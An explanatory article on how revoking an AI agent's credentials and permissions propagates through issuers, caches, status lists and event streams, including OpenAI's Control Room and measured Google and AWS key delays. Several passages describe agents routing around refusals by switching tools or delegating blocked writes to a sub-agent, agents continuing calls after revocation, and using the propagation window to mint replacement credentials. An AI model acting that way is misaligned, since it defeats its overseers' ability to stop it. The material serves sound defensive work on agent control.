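# Revoking AI agents' credentials and permissions in running systems, and why a static file cannot show that it works

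## What it means to revoke an agent's authority

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools and other services. It may read files, query a database, send messages or change code. Each action is a call to another service, which accepts the call because someone has given the agent authority to make it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define authority as the resources an agent may reach and the effects it may produce there, where an effect is a lasting change outside the agent, such as a written file or a payment. Revoking authority means withdrawing it before it would have expired. An administrator may do this because the agent has misbehaved, someone has stolen its keys, or the project is over.

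### Credentials, permissions and the machines that check them

A credential is data, such as a key, token or certificate, that an agent presents to prove who it is or what it may do. A permission is a rule that allows the agent a kind of action on a resource. In *Securing non-human identities*, a post for the network company Cloudflare, Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley compare a credential to a passport and a permission to a visa. An administrator can withdraw a permission while the credential still works, just as a government can cancel a visa and leave the passport valid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) makes a matching distinction between authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which determines whether that caller may do a particular thing.

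The issuer is the service that grants credentials and records which ones it has revoked. An enforcement point is any service or gateway that decides whether to accept an agent's call. The two are often separate machines. In OAuth 2.0, the common standard for letting one application act on a person's behalf in another, the issuer is called the authorization server and the enforcement point is called the resource server. According to the guide page *The Resource Server*, Google has dozens of resource servers (including Maps, Drive and YouTube) but a single authorization server for all of them. An administrator revokes a credential at the issuer, but the agent's calls go to the enforcement points, so the revocation has no effect until it reaches them.

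How a revocation reaches the enforcement point depends on the kind of token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the internet standard on the subject, describes two designs. In the first, the token is a handle, a string that means nothing until the enforcement point sends it to the issuer to find out what it allows. The issuer can then end the token by changing its response. In the second, the token is self-contained. The issuer writes the agent's identity, permissions and expiry time into the token and signs it with a private key, usually as the guide page *self encoded access tokens* describes. Any enforcement point can then check the signature on its own.

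Enforcement points can check self-contained tokens without contacting the issuer on every call, but this also makes the tokens harder to revoke. A signature proves that the issuer once made a statement, but as API Evangelist (2026), a commentator's blog, observes, it does not prove that the issuer still wants it honored, and nobody can unsign a token that is already in use. To refuse such a token before it expires, an enforcement point needs more recent information than the token carries.

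Agents also delegate authority, which means they pass some of it to another agent or process. An agent that splits up its task may start a helper and obtain a credential for it, ideally with narrower permissions than its own. Surapani and colleagues trace authority from the human user through the operator, the main agent and its sub-agents to the tool that does the work. They warn that this path may not be a single chain, because delegations can branch and merge.

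### One agent, at noon

Suppose a company runs an agent to maintain one of its products. The agent has permission to write to the company's code repository and to a database. At 09:00 it opened a connection to the database, which it has kept open. At 10:00 it started a second agent, with its own credential for the repository, to update the documentation. At 11:00 it scheduled a nightly job that will write a summary into the database at 02:00. At 12:00 an administrator sees something wrong and presses a button marked "revoke".

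What stops depends on what the button withdraws, and people use the word for at least five things.

Revoking an agent's authority may mean withdrawing one credential. The issuer voids the agent's repository token, for example, while the agent's other keys keep working. Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* describes a button on its software build and test service that ends access users granted through OAuth but leaves personal API tokens and browser sessions untouched. Even within OAuth, revocation can cover less than an administrator would expect. Lodderstedt and colleagues require issuers to support revoking refresh tokens, which last longer and are used to get new access tokens, but only recommend support for revoking access tokens, which are what services accept. If an issuer supports only what is required, an agent that has lost its refresh token can keep using its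 current access token until that token expires. Revoking a shared credential also cuts off every other program that uses it. An opinion column, Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026), describes an agent that shares a token with two older automations, so nobody can tell which permissions belong to which.

The administrator may instead withdraw a permission. The token stays valid and the agent can still read the repository, but the rule that let it write there is removed. This is more precise, but it works only if the service checks the rule again. SC Media reports that many systems cache an agent's permissions at the start of a task, so the agent keeps using the old permissions after the rule has changed.

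A third thing to revoke is a session, the period of access that a service opens after one successful check. The agent's database connection is one example. If the database is MySQL, the server loads a changed rule into memory immediately, but the change may not apply to an open connection right away, according to *When Privilege Changes Take Effect* in MySQL's reference manual. Changes to table and column permissions apply from the client's next request, and changes to permissions on a whole database apply when the client next selects a database. Changes to passwords and some server-wide permissions apply only to later connections, so a password changed at 12:00 does not affect a connection opened at 09:00. In MySQL's *Bug #114761 revoke statements take effect delayed* (2024), a user quoted the manual's sentence that REVOKE takes effect immediately, and the company's staff answered that this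 does not hold for connections already active. That answer is broader than the manual's list, so an administrator who has read both would still have to test whether a revocation affects an open connection.

Withdrawing a delegation means cutting the link between an agent and the second agent it delegated to. In *VERA* (2026), a proposal for workflows that span several organizations, revocation cuts only the link between one grantor and one recipient, because the recipient may also work for someone else under a separate grant and should keep that access. An administrator who revokes everything below the first agent may stop work that another team has properly authorized.

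Last, "revoke" may mean ending a running task. Stopping the agent's process prevents it from making further decisions, but does not take back what it has already handed to others. In the example, the nightly job sits in a scheduler that runs without the agent's process.

Stopping all further writes requires several steps. The issuer must void the agent's credentials in every copy of its records. The repository's gateway must be notified and discard any earlier result showing that the token was valid. The database must apply the change to the open connection, or someone must close it. Unless the second agent has independent authority to write, the issuer must also void its credential, and the gateways that serve it must be notified. Someone must delete the nightly job, or the database must recheck the job's authority at 02:00 and refuse it. Even then, a service may still carry out writes it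 had accepted by noon. Zhou and Zhang stress that revoking the credential behind a submitted request does not cancel the request; only the service executing it can do that. If the agent never received a reply, revocation will block a second attempt but won't establish whether the first one succeeded.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a very similar counterexample. A controller receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes the token that started it and sees the local process exit. But a queue has already accepted a message from the task, and a remote worker picks up the message and produces the effect anyway. All three observations were correct, but each covered only one place where the authority had been, and the authority had already moved elsewhere.

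### The revocation window

The revocation window is the time from the revocation command to the last call that any service accepts under the revoked authority. It consists of four delays.

The first delay can occur within the issuer's own systems. A large issuer keeps several copies of its records, and a copy that has not yet received the revocation command still lists the token as valid. Lodderstedt and colleagues specify that invalidation is immediate, but acknowledge that in practice there could be a "propagation delay" in which some servers have received the revocation and others have not.

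The issuer then tells the enforcement points about the revocation, either by sending a notice or by answering when asked. This process is called propagation. An enforcement point that cannot learn a token's status fails closed if it refuses the call and fails open if it accepts it.

To avoid checking every call, an enforcement point may cache the answer "valid" for some seconds or minutes. It keeps acting on that answer until the cache entry expires, which can further delay the effect of a revocation.

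The remaining delay comes from work already accepted. A service that accepted a job before it received notice of the revocation may let the job run, and the job may make further calls using the revoked authority.

When these steps follow one another, their worst cases add up:

window ≤ replication + delivery + cache lifetime + accepted work

This example uses invented figures for the repository. The issuer's copies agree within 10 seconds of a revocation, and a regional status server receives the update from them within another 30. The gateway checks that server, keeps each answer for 5 minutes, and accepts jobs that may write to the repository for up to 20 minutes. In the worst case, after a revocation at 12:00:00, the gateway checks just before 12:00:40, receives "valid", and relies on that answer until 12:05:40. Just before then it accepts a job, which writes its last file at 12:25:40.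 The window is nearly 26 minutes, although no single configured delay exceeds 20. Most revocations would finish sooner, since the worst case requires the maximum delay at every step, but an administrator who wants to promise a limit has to promise the sum of the delays. When routes run in parallel, their delays do not add, and the slowest route sets the window.

A single long or unlimited term also makes the whole sum long or unlimited. A gateway cut off from the network never receives the revocation notice, and if it fails open, it keeps accepting the token until the token expires. The nightly job recurs, so its term has no upper limit until someone removes the job or a service refuses it. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) describes a pattern with "propagation in under 30 seconds", but this is a design figure, and the article gives no measurement to support it.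 Even if the figure holds, it limits only the time the notice takes to spread and doesn't cover work already accepted. Effects can also occur after the window has closed. For example, a payment processor that accepted an instruction at 11:59 may move the money at 15:00 without another call.

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the path more finely, into six stages from the issuer's record to the absence of effects, because a system can pass several stages and fail at the next.

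### Why the window matters more for agents

People have tolerated these delays for years. A dismissed employee whose login still works for 26 minutes will probably never find out, but an agent that writes once every two seconds would make 780 writes in that time.

The usual credential lifetimes also suit agents badly, whether their tasks are long or short. A task that runs for hours on permissions cached at its start can keep using them after someone has decided to revoke them. A short task leaves behind a credential that still works. In an example from Artis, 100 agents at a time finish their tasks in 2 minutes but hold tokens valid for 15, and this cycle repeats 1,000 times a day. Each token stays valid for 13 minutes after its task ends, which adds up to more than 21,000 agent-hours a day in which a thief could use one. Artis chose the inputs to make the point, and the total measures exposure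 rather than harm, but the mismatch is real. Sub-agents also multiply the routes by which notice of a revocation must travel.

When a request is refused, an ordinary program usually does what its programmer wrote for that case, but an agent may improvise. Zhou and Zhang note that after a timeout an agent can change the arguments, split the request in two or switch to another tool, and the new attempt then no longer carries the identifier a service would use to recognize a repeat. In the noon example, an agent whose write to the repository fails might ask the second agent to make the change, which will still go through if the second agent's credential works.

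There is only thin evidence on how agents behave after their authority is revoked. Liu and colleagues took an existing agent built on gpt-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, gave it ten file and database tasks, and revoked its authority just after its first tool call. In the 20 runs where the revocation reached the gateways, 17 made further calls, 31 in all, and the gateways denied every one. The first of these calls in each run came before any refusal, so at most 14 were reactions to one. The agent gave up fairly soon. In 20 other runs, the researchers kept the revocation from reaching the gateways, although the machines that received the notice had stored it. The agent made 344 more calls in those runs, all accepted, and 145 of them changed a file or the database. It completed few of its tasks properly in any condition, so the experiment is weak evidence of how persistent a stronger agent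 would be. It does show that the agent keeps working if the gateways still accept its calls after its authority is revoked.

To an administrator, the two sets of runs could look alike, because in both the issuer had recorded the revocation and the notice had arrived. Google tells users in its console that a deleted API key can no longer be used. TechRadar's *Experts find Google API keys are still usable* reports that researchers found such keys working for between 8 and 23 minutes after deletion. A developer can write in a file that a system provides revocation, but whether a revocation takes effect depends on how the system behaves when it runs.

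## Asking the issuer at each use, and how old its answer can be

An enforcement point can avoid relying on old information about a token by asking the issuer each time an agent presents it. OAuth has one standard for clients to tell the issuer to revoke a token and another for enforcement points to ask whether a token is still valid.

### Telling the issuer

Lodderstedt and colleagues define the first exchange. The client, here the agent or the software that runs it, sends the issuer a web request containing the token and the client's login details. The client may add a hint about the token's type to help the issuer find it faster. The issuer checks the login details, confirms that it issued the token to this client, and voids the token.

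When a client asks an issuer to revoke a refresh token, the issuer should also revoke the access tokens that came from the same grant, if it supports revoking access tokens. If the client sends an access token instead, the issuer may leave the refresh token active, and the agent can then use that refresh token to get a new access token. An administrator who revokes only the access token that appears in the gateway's logs may therefore interrupt the agent for just a second or two.

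The issuer replies with a status code. Code 200 means that the token is invalid, but the issuer also sends it for a token that was never valid. Lodderstedt and colleagues reason that the purpose of the request, to make the token invalid, is already met. This makes sense for an app discarding tokens it no longer needs, but it is a problem in an emergency, because a script that sends a truncated copy of the token gets the same reply as a script that sends the right one. Code 503 means that the issuer could not handle the request. The client must then treat the token as still valid, and may try again later. If a script ignores the 503 and does not retry, the agent keeps its access.

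The revocation request also has to come from the client that holds the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote the standard with people who log out or uninstall an app in mind, and they state that it is not, in general, a countermeasure against stolen tokens. An administrator can't rely on a misbehaving agent to revoke its own token, and so usually needs another route, such as the issuer's console. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard way for a security tool or an outside identity provider to ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens. The issuer would then make the user log in again before granting new ones. The proposal is a draft, and its February version was set to expire on 29 August 2026. Using it to stop one agent would also cut off everything else that runs on the same user's tokens.

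### Asking about a token

After the issuer voids the token, the repository's gateway in the noon example still has to find out. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes how it can ask the issuer. When the agent calls, the gateway sends the agent's token to the issuer over an encrypted connection. The gateway includes its own credential, because otherwise anyone could submit guesses until one turned out to be a valid token.

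The issuer then checks whether the token has expired, whether its validity period has begun, whether someone has revoked it, whether any signature is genuine, and whether this gateway may accept it. It returns a short record with one required field, "active", which is either true or false. If the token is active, the issuer may add its permissions, the client holding it and its expiry time. If the token is inactive, the issuer should add nothing, not even the reason, to avoid disclosing more than necessary. A gateway therefore cannot distinguish a revoked token from one that has expired, or from one it has no right to ask about. A refusal in the gateway's log shows that the agent was turned away, but isn't enough on its own to show that revocation was the cause.

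A gateway can also use introspection for self-contained tokens, by checking the signature itself and then asking the issuer whether the token is still active. This gives up much of the speed advantage of self-contained tokens, but a gateway could ask only before calls that write or spend money and rely on the signature for the rest.

The answer is only as accurate as the issuer's records. Richer requires the issuer to run every check that applies, but lets each issuer decide which ones those are. Changes also still take time to reach all of the issuer's own copies of its records. Even so, asking at every use removes the largest avoidable source of delay. It also adds a network exchange to every call, and the issuer must answer a query for each call at all of its enforcement points. Most operators find this too much, so they cache the answers.

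### What a cache saves and what it lets through

Suppose an agent uses one token *r* times a second, and the gateway caches each answer from the issuer for *T* seconds. Caching cuts the number of lookups in that time from *r* × *T* to one. But if the issuer revokes the token just after that lookup, the gateway keeps accepting it until the cached answer expires, and up to *r* × *T* calls get through.

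For a token used 50 times a second and a 30-second cache, one lookup replaces 1,500, and up to 1,500 calls may pass after the revocation. If the revocation falls at a random moment in the life of the cached answer, the average is 750. A longer cache always buys fewer lookups with more exposure, but the exchange rate gets worse as the cache gets longer:

| Cache lifetime | Lookups per hour | Most calls accepted after revocation |
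|---|---|---|
| No cache | 180,000 | Only calls already past the check |
| 1 second | 3,600 | 50 |
| 5 seconds | 720 | 250 |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 1,500 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 15,000 |

Caching the issuer's answer for one second already removes 98% of the lookups. Caching it for 30 seconds removes less than 2% more of the original load, but lets a revoked token be accepted for up to 30 seconds instead of one. A long cache is therefore a poor choice for a busy token unless lookups use a lot of resources.

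A company with many agents that each make few calls gains less from caching than the single-token arithmetic suggests. If 1,000 agents each have their own token and make one call every 20 seconds, the gateway again receives 50 calls a second, but a one-second cache saves no lookups because no token is reused within a second. A 30-second cache covers an agent's next call, 20 seconds after the lookup, but expires before the one at 40 seconds, so it only halves the lookups, to 25 a second. It also does little harm, since a revoked agent gets at most one more call through.

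The cache limits how long a revoked token keeps working, but it limits the number of calls only if the agent keeps to its usual pace. An agent that speeds up to 500 calls a second could make 15,000 calls in the same 30 seconds. If several gateways serve the repository, each with its own cache, their cached answers expire at different times. An agent that is refused at one gateway and tries the next will keep access for closer to the full 30 seconds than to the average of 15.

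The limit on an answer's age also depends on when the clock starts. Many caching libraries offer a setting that restarts an entry's clock every time a program reads it. Under that setting, an agent that calls 50 times a second renews its own approval with every call, so a 30-second cache entry never expires while the agent is busy. Richer's standard still forbids the gateway from using an answer beyond the token's expiry time, if the answer includes one. Richer also notes that highly sensitive services can turn caching off and accept the extra traffic to the issuer.

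### Publishing one list for many tokens

Web browsers met the same problem with the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Certificate authorities first published certificate revocation lists (CRLs), signed lists of revoked certificates that a browser downloads whole and keeps until the next list is due. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser ask the authority about one certificate instead and keep the signed reply for a limited time. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026) note in *Token Status List (TSL)* that CRLs scale poorly and that an OCSP query reveals to a third party which website someone is visiting. In a variant called stapling, the website fetches the signed reply in advance and attaches it to the connection, so the browser doesn't have to send a query but gets an older answer.

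Looker and colleagues return to using a list, but with smaller entries. Their draft internet standard, which had reached the final editing queue by November 2026, covers access tokens among other uses. When the issuer creates a token, it writes into the token a web address and a position, say number 4,711. The address leads to a signed file containing a long row of bits. The bit at position 4,711 is 0 while the token is valid, and the issuer changes it to 1 to revoke the token. With two bits per token, the issuer can also mark a token as suspended, which would let an administrator pause an agent and restore it later.

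A gateway downloads the file, checks its signature, checks that it belongs to the address in the token, and reads the token's bit. At one bit per token, a file covering a million tokens is 125 kilobytes before compression. Compression shrinks the file most when nearly all the bits are the same, as they will be in most systems because few tokens are revoked early.

For the 1,000 slow agents, a gateway that fetches the list every 30 seconds makes two downloads a minute, compared with the 1,500 lookups that introspection with a 30-second cache needed. The issuer can host the file on an outside content network, because a forged copy would fail the signature check. The issuer also no longer learns which tokens are in use. Looker and colleagues count this as a privacy gain, and it is one for a person showing a digital identity document. But a company trying to trace a rogue agent may regret it,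 because introspection requests would have given the issuer a record of which gateways the agent had been calling.

The gateway now caches a whole list, so its copy can be out of date. The issuer can put two limits in the file. One is a time to live, the number of seconds a gateway may keep a copy before it should fetch a new one. The other is an expiry time, after which the gateway must not rely on the copy at all. The sample file in the draft has a time to live of 43,200 seconds, or 12 hours. At 50 calls a second, a revoked agent could make 2.16 million calls in that time. The sample expires 7,000 days after its issue, or about 19 years. These numbers only illustrate the format, and the draft leaves the real values to each operator. If an operator copied them, a revocation could take 12 hours to reach a gateway even if every fetch succeeded, and a gateway that couldn't fetch a new list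 could keep relying on the old one for years.

The window can be even longer than 12 hours, depending on when the gateway starts counting. Suppose the issuer publishes a list at midnight and the next one at noon, and revokes a token at 00:01. A gateway that fetches the midnight list at 11:59 and keeps it for 12 hours accepts the token until 23:59, almost 24 hours after it was revoked. If the gateway counts from the time of publication instead, it fetches the new list shortly after noon, and the window is about 12 hours. The draft allows both methods. It recommends counting from the fetch to spread the load on the server, and describes counting from publication as the method that gives critical uses the most current information. Publishing an extra list at 00:02 helps only the gateways that have not already stored the midnight list.

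A program can also misread an up-to-date list. Looker and colleagues warn that the bits within each byte run from right to left, while the bytes run from left to right. A program that gets the order wrong reads the status of some other token. Since almost all tokens are valid, it will almost always read "valid", and its developer may not notice the error until someone revokes an agent and the agent keeps working. The draft includes sample lists with known contents so that developers can test their programs.

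### When no answer comes

A request to the issuer may time out. The issuer may also reject the gateway's own credential, perhaps because it has expired, so the gateway gets an error and no information about the agent. A status list may fail to download, or its signature may not check out. In each case, the gateway must either fail closed or fail open.

One argument for failing open is that revocation is rare. If one live token in 10,000 has been revoked, a gateway that fails closed during an outage turns away 9,999 legitimate callers to stop one. Failing closed also makes every agent depend on the issuer's uptime. An issuer that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and all the company's agents stop during that time, including any that monitor a network or answer urgent requests. An attacker could also halt the company's work just by taking the issuer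 offline.

The argument for failing closed is that outages and revocations may not be independent. If a thief can block the connection between the gateway and the issuer, failing open lets the thief keep using a revoked token until the block ends or the token expires. The incident that makes an administrator revoke an agent may also have overloaded the issuer. And the one revoked caller in 10,000 may also have the most reason to keep trying. Looker and colleagues say the enforcement point should reject the token if any check of the status list fails.

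When a service cannot reach the issuer, it can apply different rules to different kinds of call. For calls that write, pay or delete, refusing the call (failing closed) is the better default, because an operator can usually repeat a refused call later but may be unable to undo an accepted one. Accepting the call (failing open) is easier to defend for calls that only read harmless data.

A gateway can also take a middle course, accepting an old answer for a limited time and then refusing. Ratify's *Revocation*, the documentation of a product that issues credentials to agents, recommends that an ordinary gateway refresh its revocation list every 60 seconds. If the refresh fails, the gateway may use its stored copy until the copy is 300 seconds old, after which it rejects every credential that the list covers. Agents can then keep working through an outage of about four minutes. At 50 calls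 a second, however, the maximum number of calls accepted after a revocation rises from 3,000 to 15,000, and a thief who can block the refresh can reach the higher limit. For robots and other devices that work offline, Ratify allows up to an hour. The vendor gives no measurements to support these recommendations, but a written maximum gives administrators a figure to include when they calculate the revocation window.

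### OpenAI's Control Room

In the examples so far, the enforcement point sits in front of a tool. OpenAI's Control Room checks authority earlier, when an agent needs output from its model. OpenAI announced the system on 9 November 2026 for use across its research infrastructure. In September, NDTV reports, an OpenAI research run had not stopped automatically as expected and continued until someone shut it down manually about 2.5 hours later.

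*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the design. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, its code requests an identifier from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the same identifier. Control Room then records the job as terminated and denies its later requests. In OAuth's terms, the identifier resembles a handle token, the inference engine is the enforcement point, and Control Room acts as the issuer.

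OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code is scattered and changes often, whereas requests to models pass through a few uniform routes. This is also an attractive place to stop an agent. An agent may have dozens of tools behind dozens of gateways, but it needs its model for every new decision, so a job cut off from the model can make no more decisions. Control Room can cut off a job without relying on the job's own code.

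However, cutting off an agent's model, like stopping its process, leaves work such as the nightly job in place. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that even the research process may keep running after it loses its authorization, though it gets no more output from the model.

OpenAI states that a job can keep making progress for at most 35 seconds after the stop instruction, and it attributes the delay to a cache that helps the system handle the volume of requests. A job making 50 model requests a second could make 1,750 more successful requests in that time. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero, which would require it to check every request afresh or push a notice to the engines the moment a job ends.

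If Control Room becomes unavailable, the engines fail closed, denying all requests. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that this rule already covered research on frontier models and was due to reach the remaining research within days. It also reports that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system. That search matters as much as the cache, since only requests that pass through the check are affected by it.

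The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, and CIOL notes that the company has disclosed no independent test results. The count starts only when the instruction reaches Control Room, so it excludes the time it takes for a monitor to detect a problem and for someone to decide how to respond. Either step can easily take longer than 35 seconds.

### Delays that outsiders have measured

A cloud provider's customers can't inspect its caches or the copies of its records, but they can delete a credential and keep using it to see when it stops working. Leon (2026) did this for Aikido, a security vendor, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. Aikido has a commercial interest in alarming findings, but Leon describes the method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

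He ran ten trials over two days. In each, he created a Google API key, deleted it, and then sent three to five requests a second with the deleted key until several minutes had passed without a valid response. He chose this rate to reach as many of Google's authentication servers as he could without straining them. The deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, the range mentioned earlier, with a median of around 16. A spot check a few weeks later was meant to rule out a temporary network fault.

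The key's success rate fell unevenly after deletion. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Leon's explanation is that some servers had received the deletion and others had not, so each result depended on where Google routed the request. This makes a refusal an unreliable way to stop an agent. Even at a 5% success rate, an agent that retried four times a second would get a call through every five seconds on average.

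The results also varied by region. In five further trials, Leon deleted a key and sent requests in parallel from virtual machines in the eastern United States, western Europe and Southeast Asia. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of the American requests succeeded, against 60% of the European and 32% of the Asian ones. Over the whole window, the median success rate was 22% from Asia and about 49% from both the United States and Europe. Leon had expected more requests to succeed from the machines farther from the United States, and could not explain from outside why fewer did. He suggests regional infrastructure, caching or routing as possible causes. A machine in Singapore does not necessarily reach a server in Singapore, so grouping the results by where requests came from gives little evidence of where the slow servers are.

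Ten trials cannot establish a maximum, because an eleventh trial like them would have a 1 in 11 chance of lasting longer than all of them. Leon says a higher request rate might have found a longer window. He advises customers to treat deleting a key as a 30-minute operation, which is a sensible margin but not a proven limit. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* repeats Aikido's numbers and reports no separate measurement.

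The delay depended very much on the kind of credential. Keys for Google's mapping and data services showed the same delay as keys for its Gemini models, but a newer format of Gemini key stopped working about 1 minute after deletion. Keys for service accounts, which Google provides for software rather than people, stopped after about 5 seconds. Leon gives rounded figures and does not state how many trials they are based on, but they suggest that a company of Google's size does not need 20 minutes to make a deletion take effect across its systems. The format matters to a platform that creates a separate key for each agent's task, because with the older keys, a 2-minute task may leave behind a key that works for another 23 minutes.

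During the window, Google's console no longer displays the deleted key, and it gives administrators no way to speed up the deletion or confirm that it has finished. A traffic graph does show successful requests made with the key. But it groups rejected requests from all deleted keys under one label, "UNKNOWN", so an administrator can't tell someone still trying a stolen key from a forgotten program using a key deleted last week.

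Google first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". As Leon understood Google's position, the delay was a known property of the system, not a security issue. On 22 May 2026 Google reopened the report and classed it P0, a label companies usually keep for their most urgent bugs. Leon's post records the reopening but no fix, so a customer who still uses the older keys should assume the long delay remains until a new measurement shows otherwise.

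Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has a much shorter delay. Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* puts it at about 4 seconds for changes in IAM, the part of AWS that manages identities and permissions. The management side shows a change at once, he writes, but the machines that enforce it lag behind. *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence*, by Sonrai Security, another security vendor, also puts the delay at a few seconds. Leon's longest window for Google is more than 300 times as long as the 4-second delay, but the comparison is inexact because 4 seconds is an approximate typical delay and Leon's figure is the worst of ten trials.

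An agent making 50 calls a second could make 200 in four seconds. This is tolerable for most credentials. It is more serious if the credential allows its holder to create others, because the holder can use the remaining seconds to create a replacement that the original revocation does not affect. After revoking such a credential, an administrator should look for anything created with it up to the end of the window, including the seconds after the console showed it as gone.

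AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* says that a change made in one place may not be visible everywhere immediately, and that customers should verify it has spread before production work depends on it.

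## Sending notices of revocation to the services that must enforce it

With introspection and status lists, the enforcement point has to fetch the current status itself. An issuer can instead send a notice each time it revokes something, so that no enforcement point has to wait for a cached answer to expire. The main standard for such notices is the *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025). It describes how one service reports security events about people, devices and "robotic principals" to another. The last term is broad enough to include agents.

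### Transmitters, receivers and events

The service that sends the notices is the transmitter, here usually the issuer. The service that receives them is the receiver, which may be a gateway or a program that passes notices on to several gateways. To open an event stream, the receiver sends the transmitter a list of the event types it requests. The transmitter replies with a list of the types it will send, which may be shorter. In one of the framework's examples, a receiver requests three types and gets two, because the transmitter doesn't support the third. An administrator who has seen only the request might wrongly believe that the gateway will receive notices of revocation.

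The framework specifies how events are sent, and *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP), a companion standard, defines what they mean (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025). The most relevant event is "session revoked", which means that a session has ended early. "Token claims change" gives new values for information in a token, such as a lower role, so it suits the withdrawal of a permission. "Credential change" covers revoked credentials, but its list of credential types, which includes passwords, certificates and hardware keys, omits API keys. The transmitter and the receiver must therefore agree on a name for that type before they can use the event for an agent's API key.

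The transmitter signs each event so that the receiver can detect a forgery. The event contains the transmitter's address, the intended receiver, the event's identifier, the time of issue, the event type and the subject (the person, session or token it concerns). It may also include a reason and the time of the revocation. In CAEP's invented sample events, the revocation happens 168 seconds before the notice is issued. With real events, a receiver could compare the two times to see how long the transmitter took to issue the notice.

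An event reports that something has happened but does not itself require the receiver to act. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide how its receivers handle events, from treating them as information to mandatory enforcement. A receiver can therefore comply with the standard even if it only writes "session revoked" to a log and lets the agent continue.

Two internet standards define how events reach the receiver. In push delivery (RFC 8935), the receiver supplies a web address and the transmitter sends events there. In poll delivery (RFC 8936), the transmitter supplies the address and the receiver collects waiting events from it. Polling suits a gateway that accepts no connections from outside, but each event waits until the next poll. If the receiver does not choose a method, the transmitter must assume polling, so a developer who forgets the setting and waits for pushed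 events will get none.

Both documents are finished standards. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body for digital identity, announced their approval in September 2025 and does not revise final specifications. Its *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), which lists the minimum features that products need to exchange these events, is still a draft, and a product can comply without supporting every use case in it. Software support is less mature. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, can transmit the events, but Liu and colleagues describe that feature as experimental.

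### From the click to the deny list

In the noon example, suppose four gateways control access to the code repository and share one receiver. At 12:00 the administrator revokes the agent's session, and the issuer records this and creates a "session revoked" event. The agent loses access to the repository only when all four gateways have added it to their deny lists, the lists of callers they refuse.

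The transmitter may never send the event. Some transmitters send events about every relevant subject by default, while others send events only about subjects that the receiver has added to the stream. In the second case, the transmitter sends no notices about the documentation agent that started at 10:00 until the receiver adds it. A success reply does not prove that the agent was added, because a transmitter may silently ignore the request, for instance when the subject has objected to sharing.

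The stream may also be paused or disabled. While it is paused, the transmitter should hold events for later but may drop some, and while it is disabled, the transmitter keeps none. A transmitter can also set an inactivity timeout, after which it may pause, disable or delete the stream. Under push delivery, only the receiver's own requests about the stream count as activity, so a stream can time out even if the receiver accepts every event. The transmitter must send a notice before it pauses or disables a stream, which helps if someone has programmed the receiver to react.

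If the event arrives, the receiver checks its signature and origin. Some transmitters declare parts of the event's subject critical, such as the tenant, which is the customer account a user belongs to. A receiver that cannot interpret a critical part must discard the event. This prevents it from acting against the wrong user, but it also leaves the revoked agent with access.

The receiver must then work out which user or agent the event is about. The issuer may identify an agent by an email address, while the gateways use a delegation number. Liu and colleagues had to write their own adapter to convert Keycloak's session events into the identifiers their gateways used. SailPoint's *Managing Receivers*, the manual for a commercial product, includes a step for configuring the subject ID that links an event to a particular user. If this configuration is wrong, a receiver may accept the event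 but block no one or the wrong party.

Even a correct identifier can cover too little or too much. An event can name a single token by its issuer and serial number, but revoking that token does not stop an agent that has already fetched a new one. An event that names a user but no session applies to all of that user's sessions, including those the person is using without the agent.

Finally, the receiver passes the revocation to the gateways, and each adds an entry to its deny list. A gateway has to keep the entry until the agent's last token expires. The event can't supply that date in the usual field, because the framework bans expiry fields from events so that software won't confuse events with access tokens. The gateway must get the date elsewhere or keep the entry indefinitely. If it holds the list only in memory, it loses the list when it restarts. A fifth gateway that starts at 12:05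 to handle extra traffic begins with an empty list unless it copies one from the others. Because an event reports only a change, a gateway that missed it has no sign that the agent was revoked, whereas a status list would show the agent's current status.

Because revocations are rare, a receiver also cannot easily tell a quiet stream from a broken one. Tulshibagwale and colleagues therefore let the receiver request a verification event. The receiver supplies a string of characters, and the transmitter must return it in an event on the stream. This tests the path from transmitter to receiver, but it does not test the gateways, which come after the receiver in the example.

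### Why an acknowledged notice does not come back

A transmitter treats an event as pending until the receiver acknowledges it. The receiver acknowledges a pushed event in its reply, and a polled event by including the event's identifier in a later request. When Liu and colleagues polled Keycloak, their first request returned one signed event, and their second acknowledged that event and returned none.

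The acknowledgment confirms only that the receiver has the event. Suppose that at 12:00:02 the receiver stores the event and acknowledges it, then fails to reach two of the four gateways. At 12:10 a technician notices and polls the transmitter for missed events. The transmitter correctly returns nothing, because it has no event left to deliver. Meanwhile, the two gateways keep accepting the agent's calls, as gateways did when Liu and colleagues deliberately blocked the handoff from the receiver.

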